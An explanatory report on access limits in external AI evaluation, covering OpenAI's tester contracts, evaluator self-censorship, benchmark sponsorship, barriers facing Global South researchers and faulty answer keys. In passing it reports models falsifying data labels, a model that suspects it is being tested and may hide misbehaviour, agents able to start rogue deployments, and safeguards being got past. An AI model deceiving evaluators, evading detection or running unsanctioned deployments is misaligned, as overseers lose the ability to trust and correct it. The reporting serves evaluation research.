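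Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied to its testers, it couldn't tell the public, at least until the model was released. This restriction matters because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

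The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, first through OpenAI's executives and then directly if necessary. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation, so it is far from a neutral access committee.

### How the terms have changed

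These terms are better for critics than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One clause requires testers to get written approval before they publish or disclose their work. Another treats the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Read strictly, that second clause would have barred a tester from telling readers what she had agreed to leave out.

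One excerpt is less strict and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly released versions of OpenAI's technology without written approval. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, offered to pay all its testers, and did not make any payment depend on the results.

Apollo's terms for the new programme, as Mowshowitz quotes them, allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency".

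| Arrangement | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Refuse written approval, at least for work on unreleased models | Perhaps nothing, since the terms are confidential |
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Withhold non-public information, or leave before approving any | Whether missing information mattered to the conclusions |
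| Transluce's pilot, late 2026 | Request redactions, and bar results on internal-only models | What OpenAI refused or restricted, and the effect |
| Apollo's pilot, late 2026 | Request redactions, and decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

The last column matters a lot to readers of the finished report. If Apollo says that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion, they can trust the conclusion less or press OpenAI for the evidence. But they can't tell whether the missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing, and the person who knows has promised not to disclose what it said.

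### METR on its own restraint

The frankest account of an evaluator holding back is METR's own, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose.

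No company had the right to approve METR's public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. METR told readers that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore do not have to guess how the redactions affected those conclusions, although METR decided what counted as important. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

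Participants could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, at any time before they approved the use of their information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and dropped out. Such a withdrawal would also be a form of selection, made by the company itself.

METR says it relies on good working relationships with these companies and that this affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

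Although a careful editor would cut a claim like that about anybody, METR probably wouldn't always have cut it about a company whose cooperation it didn't need, since it brings up the omissions while discussing its relationships with the companies it relies on. The lack of comparisons between companies may be the larger loss, because legislators and customers would very much like to know which company watches its agents least carefully, and METR was well placed to tell them.

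METR still published its uncomfortable main conclusion, that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A reader commented beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right, but in this case the relationship appears to have kept only some details and rankings from readers.

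### Mild findings from limited access

Even an evaluator who is hostile to a company and unafraid to criticize it may have little to report if the company shows her very little. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed public evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model and information about it, and days rather than weeks to test it. For example, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

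Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With *black-box* access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written-out reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. *White-box* access gives full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Less access leads to more false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. It can also lead evaluators to overstate a danger because they had no time to repeat a test, so companies can also benefit from granting more access.

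They acknowledge that wider access could expose trade secrets and take up company staff's time. They think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, would probably keep both problems manageable.

Limited information also forces evaluators to rely on a company's claims. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own tests and partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. The AI Security Institute is a government body that sells nothing to OpenAI, but limited access restricted its testing too. In April 2026 it found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against computer crime after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

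Good evaluators disclose the limits of their findings. Apollo Research had three days to test OpenAI's Astra model, and could see its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company would want to advertise that result. But Astra said it suspected it was being tested in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) similarly said it might worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

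A mild report has at least three possible explanations. The company may have picked a mild evaluator, the evaluator may have held back, or she may not have seen enough to say more, for example because she ran out of time. Treating every cautious report as proof of capture would therefore wrongly accuse some evaluators.

### Apollo complains in public

Apollo Research both compromised on access this autumn and criticised the limits. In September it said that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access. In November it accepted what it called "scoped rules of access" for a pilot in which six people would work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access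 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". The announced assessment, however, covered training, testing and internal use. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

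Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during talks that have not yet finished, so OpenAI may still widen the access. Outsiders can't check which side has described the scope of the access correctly.

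The complaint is evidence against the idea that approved evaluators keep quiet to protect their access, since Apollo had a team going into the building and attacked the terms anyway. In his reply, Chen reasonably objected to the statement's accuracy, but he also objected to Apollo making it during the negotiations. The next evaluator with a grievance will have read his reply and might raise the grievance privately. If OpenAI gives Apollo more access, that evaluator will instead see a reason to complain publicly.

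### The sponsor that could see the answers

FrontierMath is a clearer case of an interested party's privileges, because the restricted material was the test itself. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, introduced this test of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems secret to prevent contamination. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revision of its paper at about the same time, but few people noticed until a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it in January 2025.

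Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a hold-out set that Epoch was preparing, for which it would not get the solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

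Epoch said it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It promised to be more open about funding and access in future, and now tells readers which problems OpenAI can see.

People who distrust sponsors have a strong example here. Epoch kept the problems secret to prevent contamination, yet the gate admitted a company that trains models. A mathematician with no connection to any AI company, who might have found badly worded problems, had no such access. The contract also kept contributors from objecting, since they could hardly complain about a sponsor they didn't know they had. Nobody had to be timid for this to happen. (Sponsorship needn't work this way, and by its makers' account it didn't with BioTIER.)

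The other reading is that OpenAI's money paid for a difficult test that Epoch might not have been able to afford, and that OpenAI didn't control the results. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. A sponsored evaluator could therefore publish a score its sponsor would not have chosen. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was not the same as the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different set of problems.

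### Telling selection from self-censorship

*Selection* means the company admits people whose criticism would have been mild anyway, while *self-censorship* means people say less once they have access they could lose. The remedy depends on which is happening, as it does with company ties in social media research.

OpenAI's four choices give some support to each side. METR and Apollo had worked with the company before. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. But METR and Apollo were also known for awkward findings, and although Mowshowitz says the programme falls short of Altman's promise, he calls all four good picks. If OpenAI had wanted flattery, it could have chosen less critical organisations. We still don't know what a more hostile organisation would have reported if OpenAI had invited one.

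Published reports alone can't show whether a company chose milder evaluators or the evaluators left out some of their findings, because both can reduce the number of reported faults by the same amount. Suppose a test has ten faults. Half of the qualified evaluators are harsh and would report eight of them, and half are mild and would report four, so a fair sample would report six on average. If the company picks two harsh evaluators and eight mild ones, the average falls to 4.8. If it picks five of each but everyone leaves out a fifth of the faults they would otherwise report, the average is also 4.8. Someone would have to change one part of the arrangement at a time to separate the two effects.

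| Who picks the evaluators, and whether they can lose access | Average faults reported if the problem is selection | Average faults reported if the problem is self-censorship |
|---|---|---|
| The company picks and can withdraw access | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A lottery picks and the company can withdraw access | 6 | 4.8 |
| The company picks and access is guaranteed | 4.8 | 6 |

These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that a guarantee removes the fear completely. Real evaluators also worry about jobs and friendships, so a guarantee would probably remove only some of their fear. If both problems exist, each change should help a little.

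Everyone in the comparison has to read the same material. Comparing METR's writing about companies that give it access with its writing about companies that don't would be misleading, because access also changes what evaluators know. They may become less critical because they have learned that their suspicions were wrong.

An easier check could compare the private and public versions of evaluators' reports. METR has its private reports to the four companies, and OpenAI's board committee will get the unredacted version of Transluce's report. Someone both sides trust could count the criticisms that appear only in the private versions and sort them by whether the company removed them or the evaluator dropped them. This would miss anything the evaluator never wrote down. It would probably also understate the problem, because the company reads the private version too.

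The full experiment isn't practical for embedded assessors, since there are four of them and each has a different job. It is much more practical for restricted test questions, which a person can read in a few days. The owner, or preferably an outsider, would choose a test with known faults and include some that correcting an answer key can't fix, such as questions that measure the wrong skill. With the spread of harsh and mild readers assumed above, detecting the gap between 4.8 and 6 would take roughly 45 readers in each of the two groups. Few test owners will ever have 90 qualified applicants, so several would have to run the experiment together.

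## How the gates bear on researchers in the Global South

A scholar in Nairobi may be missing from a test's list of approved readers because the gatekeeper turned her down, because a law barred her country, or because she had no money for the work and never applied. The first two are gates, and whoever set them can change them. Fairer vetting wouldn't fix a lack of money.

Without any count of applicants, the closest evidence is a study by Adan and colleagues of who controls AI evaluation in Africa and in joint tests between governments. It covers evaluation in general rather than applications for restricted test sets, so it is better evidence of what researchers can do with a test than of who is granted access.

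### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues judge each project on four things:

- *Power* has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and models that the test needs.
- *Access* means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, such as who is eligible, for how long, and whether they can renew.
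- *Adequacy* means that the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it claims to describe.
- *Independence* means that evaluators can choose, run, repeat and publish tests without anyone's approval.

They searched for African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 candidates closely and kept 12. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

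| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | A multilingual joint safety test; a US study of medical AI; a Spanish study of ultrasound scans | None in the joint test; not assessed in the other two |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Three language tests (Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench) | Partial |
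| Africans | Shared | Lelapa AI's language model and its tests | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | High |
| Africans | Nobody, as they ran no models | A Kenyan critique of a medical test; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | Free to criticise, but not to build an alternative |

In the twelve projects Adan and colleagues examined, African participants who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

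Some ratings depend on counting a charity's grant as the evaluator's own infrastructure, on the grounds that the charity can't take it back at will during the funded period, whereas a company can withdraw free computing credits. Sunbird therefore rates "high" even though a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for its computing and may not be renewed. The distinction seems fair for a single study, but less so for a critic who wants to check every new model. The SAfriSenti team also rates "high" with no outside funding, using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

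To find out whether the pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the three joint testing exercises of the international network of government AI institutes. With ten members and three exercises, one of which the United States did not join, this gave 29 records. Seven are blank because the report on the first exercise named only the three institutes that led it. Thirteen of the other 22 show an institute running models, including every record for an institute that led an exercise.

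Kenya's institute took on more of the design over time. In the second exercise, in February 2025, its staff marked AI models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In the third, in July 2025, they also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools for them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks, including these ten, and the rest came from public datasets. Singapore ran the tests. No document records Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

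There is no record that Canada, a rich country, ran models either. Its institute translated, marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did in Kiswahili. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues found no sign that it designed any. Singapore led or co-led all three exercises, and *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts it and Kenya as the network's two Global South members.

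National wealth doesn't explain who ran the models. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run them and couldn't, or preferred to work on languages. A report may also have left out some of the roles that countries played.

Kenya received the test material, and its staff translated the tasks and marked transcripts of what the AI agents did. That is more access than most outside critics of a restricted test can expect. The records don't show that Kenya had any way to run the test again or any right to reuse the data afterwards.

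### Gates that never mention a country

A gatekeeper can put scholars in the Global South at a disadvantage just by not answering their emails. The best evidence comes from requests for research data outside AI. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, sent 16,000 emails to scientists who had promised to share their data on request. Each email came from an invented PhD student, and the researchers varied the student's name, university and purpose at random.

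| What the email showed | Replies | Compared with | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university in England | 14.4% | A university in South Africa | 12.5% |
| A university ranked about 150th in the world | 14.5% | A university ranked below 1,000th | 12.4% |
| A white English student | 14.7% | A Black South African student | 12.1% |

Each gap is only about two percentage points, and more than 85% of the emails got no reply, whoever sent them. A gatekeeper who answered every request would therefore help a South African applicant far more than one who only stopped favouring England. Nearly 95% of the replies were positive, and that share did not differ significantly between groups. The bias was in who got a reply, so a gatekeeper who counted only written refusals would not detect it.

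The gap could be wider for hazardous test questions. In a companion experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for copies of paywalled articles, and the university's rank made no significant difference. They suggest that scientists rely more on the institution's name when asked for data because sharing data feels riskier than sharing an article. If that is right, gatekeepers may rely on the name even more when a file is about dangerous viruses.

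Track-record tests can favor less independent evaluators. The BioTIER paper's rule, which the invented lecturer fails, might also exclude Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team, since their rated projects were on speech recognition and the sentiment of tweets, not AI safety. Kenya's AI safety institute, the least independent of the three, would probably pass.

A record of grants and publications also costs money to build. A dean at a South African university told Ibrahim and colleagues that an open-access paper in a journal like *Nature* costs about 40,000 rand and earns 18,000 in government subsidy. He had stopped publishing that way. A gatekeeper who counts papers in famous journals is therefore partly selecting for researchers who could pay to publish there.

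Researchers outside a closed network have a harder time getting references. In the same interviews, a Nigerian scholar said of researchers at richer institutions that "they don't trust Nigerians", and a South African said all his collaborators were in African countries. The South African could easily find a referee, but perhaps not one a gatekeeper in Boston had heard of. There were only 13 interviews, and the scholars may have misread some of the people who turned them away, but their accounts suggest why someone might not bother to apply.

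A critic who wants to check a company's score has to run the questions on the company's model. Adan and colleagues looked up the terms of the programmes that supply African evaluators with credits or grants. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic tied access to a particular project and Amazon's credits ran for 12 months, after which researchers had to apply again. The IrokoBench team combined support from five sources. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish, so a critic couldn't know in advance whether publishing a harsh finding would break them.

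Researchers in the Global South and American academics both use computing credits, but more of the Americans have a university machine to fall back on. An evaluator without one could wait six weeks for restricted data and find that her credits had expired.

Secure computing requirements are a similar burden. An applicant whose employer has no approved server may have to use the gatekeeper's own secure room. If that room is in London, an applicant from Kampala needs a flight, a hotel and a visa, which the consulate can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

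Handing requests to an AI model might not make decisions more neutral. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) describes a simulation in which five models played a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The three large commercial models favoured the applicant from the Global South, largely because her country was poorer, while the two small models favoured the applicant from the Global North. But when a model had only one request to consider, it approved the request wherever the applicant was from. Evaluation data can be copied, so a gatekeeper seldom has to choose between two applicants. The single-request results may therefore be the better guide, but they are also worrying because a model that approves every request isn't vetting applicants.

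### Bars that name a country

Some rules explicitly exclude applicants by country. On 2 April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave two days' notice that the agency would bar institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, which covers subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. A spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* said the agency would also end ongoing projects.

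The security reasons are about personal data. The Justice Department, whose rule NIH cited, fears that hostile governments will use AI to combine large datasets, identify Americans with hidden links to the federal government, and target them for espionage or blackmail. It also warns, in a passage that SecurityWeek quotes, that such data could help those governments intimidate academics, journalists and dissidents. Paul Hastings' *DOJ and CISA Issue Final Rules Regulating Export of Bulk Sensitive Data* explains that a government can be on the list only if it has seriously threatened American security and poses a risk of exploiting the data.

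For patient records, it is reasonable to judge the country as well as the applicant, because an honest researcher offers little protection if her government can order her university to hand over the files. But questions about viruses contain no patient records, so a gatekeeper who copied the list of countries for restricted evaluation data would need other reasons. She might say that she can't enforce a contract in Tehran, or that a state weapons programme would want the answers. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a government with its own virologists probably needs the answers less than an amateur does.

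The list is also short. It leaves out India, Brazil and Indonesia and includes no African country, so a similar list wouldn't explain why a test had no Kenyan readers.

Export rules can reach much further. The Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use that model or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive restricted models, not test data. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method for getting past Fable's safeguards had exposed only minor flaws, which other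 public models could also find.

The fear may have been justified, but the order applied to far more people than the fear concerned. The order relied on a regulation aimed at particular countries, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the regulation's use against every foreign person unprecedented. When the department let "trusted partners" back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, it also exempted their foreign employees. A Kenyan engineer at one of those organisations could use the model again, while a Kenyan professor in Nairobi still couldn't. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department later withdrew the controls altogether.

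An Iranian scholar at a British university could still apply under the wording of NIH's notice, which bars applicants by their institution's location. The export order barred people by nationality, so moving to Britain wouldn't have helped her.

Export law may fit some restricted evaluation data better than it fitted Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown notes that the law defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use something. A detailed answer key could well contain such information. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so a test maker who withholds a file for safety may bring it under rules that would not have applied if she had posted it online.

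### Which remedy for which obstacle

If a grant would get an applicant what she needs, the obstacle is probably a lack of money rather than a gate. For example, the Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, argued that the test relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. The critique was based on published documents and involved no model runs. Had OpenAI kept those documents secret, a grant wouldn't have replaced them. But the critique also proposed an alternative test, which would need funding to build even with open documents.

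Researchers may also be unable to run an evaluation that needs little hardware. The Spanish ultrasound study used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card, but Adan and colleagues say the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional support and authority to run the evaluation.

| Obstacle | Would a grant remove it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
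| The gatekeeper doesn't know the university, or doesn't reply | No | Checks on the person, and a deadline for answering every request |
| The rule asks for earlier AI safety work | Not soon | Accepting work in related fields, or a short test of competence |
| The referee must be someone the gatekeeper knows | No | Gatekeepers from several regions, who know different people |
| Computing credits run out | Yes | Funding for several years that a company can't withdraw |
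| The applicant must read the data in a distant secure room | Mostly, if she can get a visa | A travel grant, or a room at a university in her region |
| The law bars her country or nationality | No | A licence or exemption, or a cleared reader who follows her instructions |

Some evidence suggests that having gatekeepers from several regions would help. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for paywalled articles, their Nigerian and Pakistani students had more success with scientists who worked in the students' own region. But few data holders work in Africa. Only 109 of the 16,000 requests for data went to scientists at African universities.

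Adan and colleagues mostly recommend remedies for a lack of control and resources. They want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the exercise, and they want funders to support institutions for years instead of paying project by project. These changes would let Kenya's institute run its own fraud tasks, but the lecturer still wouldn't qualify under the wording of the BioTIER paper. SecureBio could change that wording in an afternoon at no cost.

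The cleared reader is the most useful remedy for a researcher whom the law bars from access, because she never receives the file. The reader would still have to be careful, since a report explaining exactly why an answer was wrong might give her technical information that the law forbids her to have. A lawyer might need to read the report before she does.

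## What is lost when critics cannot read the data

Nobody can list the faults that excluded critics would have found in restricted tests. The closest evidence is the faults outsiders have found in tests that anyone could read. The three open tests described next show what kinds of mistakes readers catch, but not how many mistakes restricted tests contain. Only one of them covers knowledge related to weapons.

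### Wrong answers and shortcuts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in January 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, was testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions when it noticed answers that looked wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it then checked the answers using human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, give or take 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key said oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this artificial element, and they expect it to be a solid.

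FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected questions. Writers had to show that leading AI models got a question wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Questions with wrong answer keys were very likely to pass this filter, because a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. A secret test filtered this way would have the same problem, but fewer people could read the questions and report the errors.

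The makers responded with their own check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate would be 25% if a single dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, which the makers consider close to FutureHouse's method. They also note that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. The two checks covered different sets of questions, and a dissenting expert may be mistaken. But even the makers' figure leaves nearly a fifth of the answers in dispute, and they ran the check because an outsider had complained.

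The second test is closer to the restricted kind. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developers remove the subject from its training data. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 four-option biology questions in the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three AI models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test.

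Those 405 questions still measure some knowledge. One is about what a viral enzyme does, and a model with knowledge of virology can probably pick out the only true statement among the options without seeing the question. A model trained on unfiltered text got 73% of the 405 right, while one trained without the biology got 49%. But the shortcuts affect the overall result. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the whole test and 43% on the other 868 questions, so a company that had set its danger threshold at 50% could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions of the test.

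An older audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), found even more faults in virology questions. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from law to medicine. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. An estimated 6.49% of the whole test was faulty, but the experts found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer in the key. For one question, the key gave sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the wrong answers were to easy questions, which suggests that someone had copied them incorrectly from a textbook. Other virology questions were unclear or had more than one right answer.

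The checkers agreed well but not perfectly on virology, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The faulty questions also changed which models looked best. Among ten leading models of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked eighth on all 100 virology questions but tied for first on the sound ones.

### A critic with no name or employer

Some critics can be useful without seeing the test data. A writer using the pseudonym 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation about biological weapons in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on openly released AI models. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn argued that most of the evidence rested on one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No comparison group tried to find the same information with a search engine, so the experiment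 couldn't show that the chatbots made it easier to find.

A second study, which came out while 1a3orn was writing, had the same gap. People with some training in biology questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, and found several but not all of the necessary steps. 1a3orn also noted that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and suspected that it might have been paying for conclusions it already held. The funding pattern can't establish that, because a charity sincerely worried about the risk would have funded much the same people.

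A co-author of the second study replied that a search-engine group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had considered including one but decided against it. The co-author accepted that the study didn't show that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk, but still expected later models to increase it, because a model can work as a cheap tutor and not just as a library. Other readers objected that the policy paper had recommended that developers assess the risks of new models before releasing them, not that existing models be banned.

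1a3orn was right about the missing comparison group, and the people criticised largely agreed. But a critique of experiments on 2023 models can't settle whether the forecast was right. By 2025, several companies could no longer use their own tests to rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices.

Readers could see from the published methods that the comparison group was missing. 1a3orn could not assess Anthropic's own experiments, which the post calls the best of the evidence, because they rested on data "that no one outside of Anthropic can even see". Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the company declined to say more about its findings.

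| Critic | Material | Would an affiliation test admit them? | Would the BioTIER paper's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Doubtful, as it works on AI for science |
| O'Brien and colleagues (EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford) | WMDP-Bio | Yes | Yes |
| Gema and colleagues (mostly European universities) | MMLU | Yes | Depends on each university's record in AI safety |
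| 1a3orn | Published studies | No | No |

Everyone in the table who found faults in test questions would have passed an affiliation check. This partly supports admitting only known institutions, but there are only four cases, and people without an employer may report errors where nobody notices. A gatekeeper worried about contamination would also have had a reason to refuse FutureHouse, because it builds AI systems.

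1a3orn, whom Semafor describes as an anonymous technology and science blogger, didn't name an employer. By 1a3orn's account, two of the first study's authors worked for SecureBio, which now decides who may read the BioTIER prompts. To get them, 1a3orn would have to ask an organisation whose staff had written research that 1a3orn called propaganda. A neutral access committee could solve part of this problem by checking critics' identities privately and letting them publish under pseudonyms.

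### Ways to check a test without holding it

A critic of a restricted test may want to check an answer, judge whether the test measures real danger, re-score the results after removing bad questions, or find out whether a model was trained on the test. Owners can offer her several alternatives to a copy of the test.

The simplest way to let critics check some of the data is to publish a sample. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, for example, publishes two of its 107 tasks. If a fifth of a test's answers were wrong, a critic who read two randomly chosen questions would find no errors 64% of the time. With 20 random questions, the chance of missing the problem drops to about 1%. Someone other than the owner should draw the sample, because an owner picking examples will tend to pick good ones. If the sample includes only harmless questions, it won't reveal much about the dangerous ones.

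A sample can also help detect contamination. Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public set. A critic can make this comparison if the owner publishes both scores.

In a sanitised release, the owner removes the hazardous details and publishes the rest, as Zhu and colleagues plan to do with BioDisclose's prompts. This rarely helps critics check an answer, because the missing detail is often what makes the answer right or wrong. But a release can be useful without containing any biology. A critic needs only the length of each option and the position of the correct one to discover that the longest option in WMDP-Bio is right 46% of the time. An owner could publish those numbers even for a test about the most dangerous viruses. The owner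 could also publish each model's result on every question, with the questions identified only by code number. Critics could then re-score the models once someone had established which questions were faulty.

### Sending the analysis to the data

Instead of giving the critic the data, an owner can run the critic's program on it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a system that could be adapted for this. They built it so that a test's owner could examine a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets:

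1. One side rents a *secure enclave*, a cloud computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software, and check that it is running what they agreed.
3. Each side can upload a mock version of its test or model, so that the other can write code that works with it.
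4. They upload the real test and the real model. Code runs only if both sides have approved it, though each may hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations that can't send data out.
5. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

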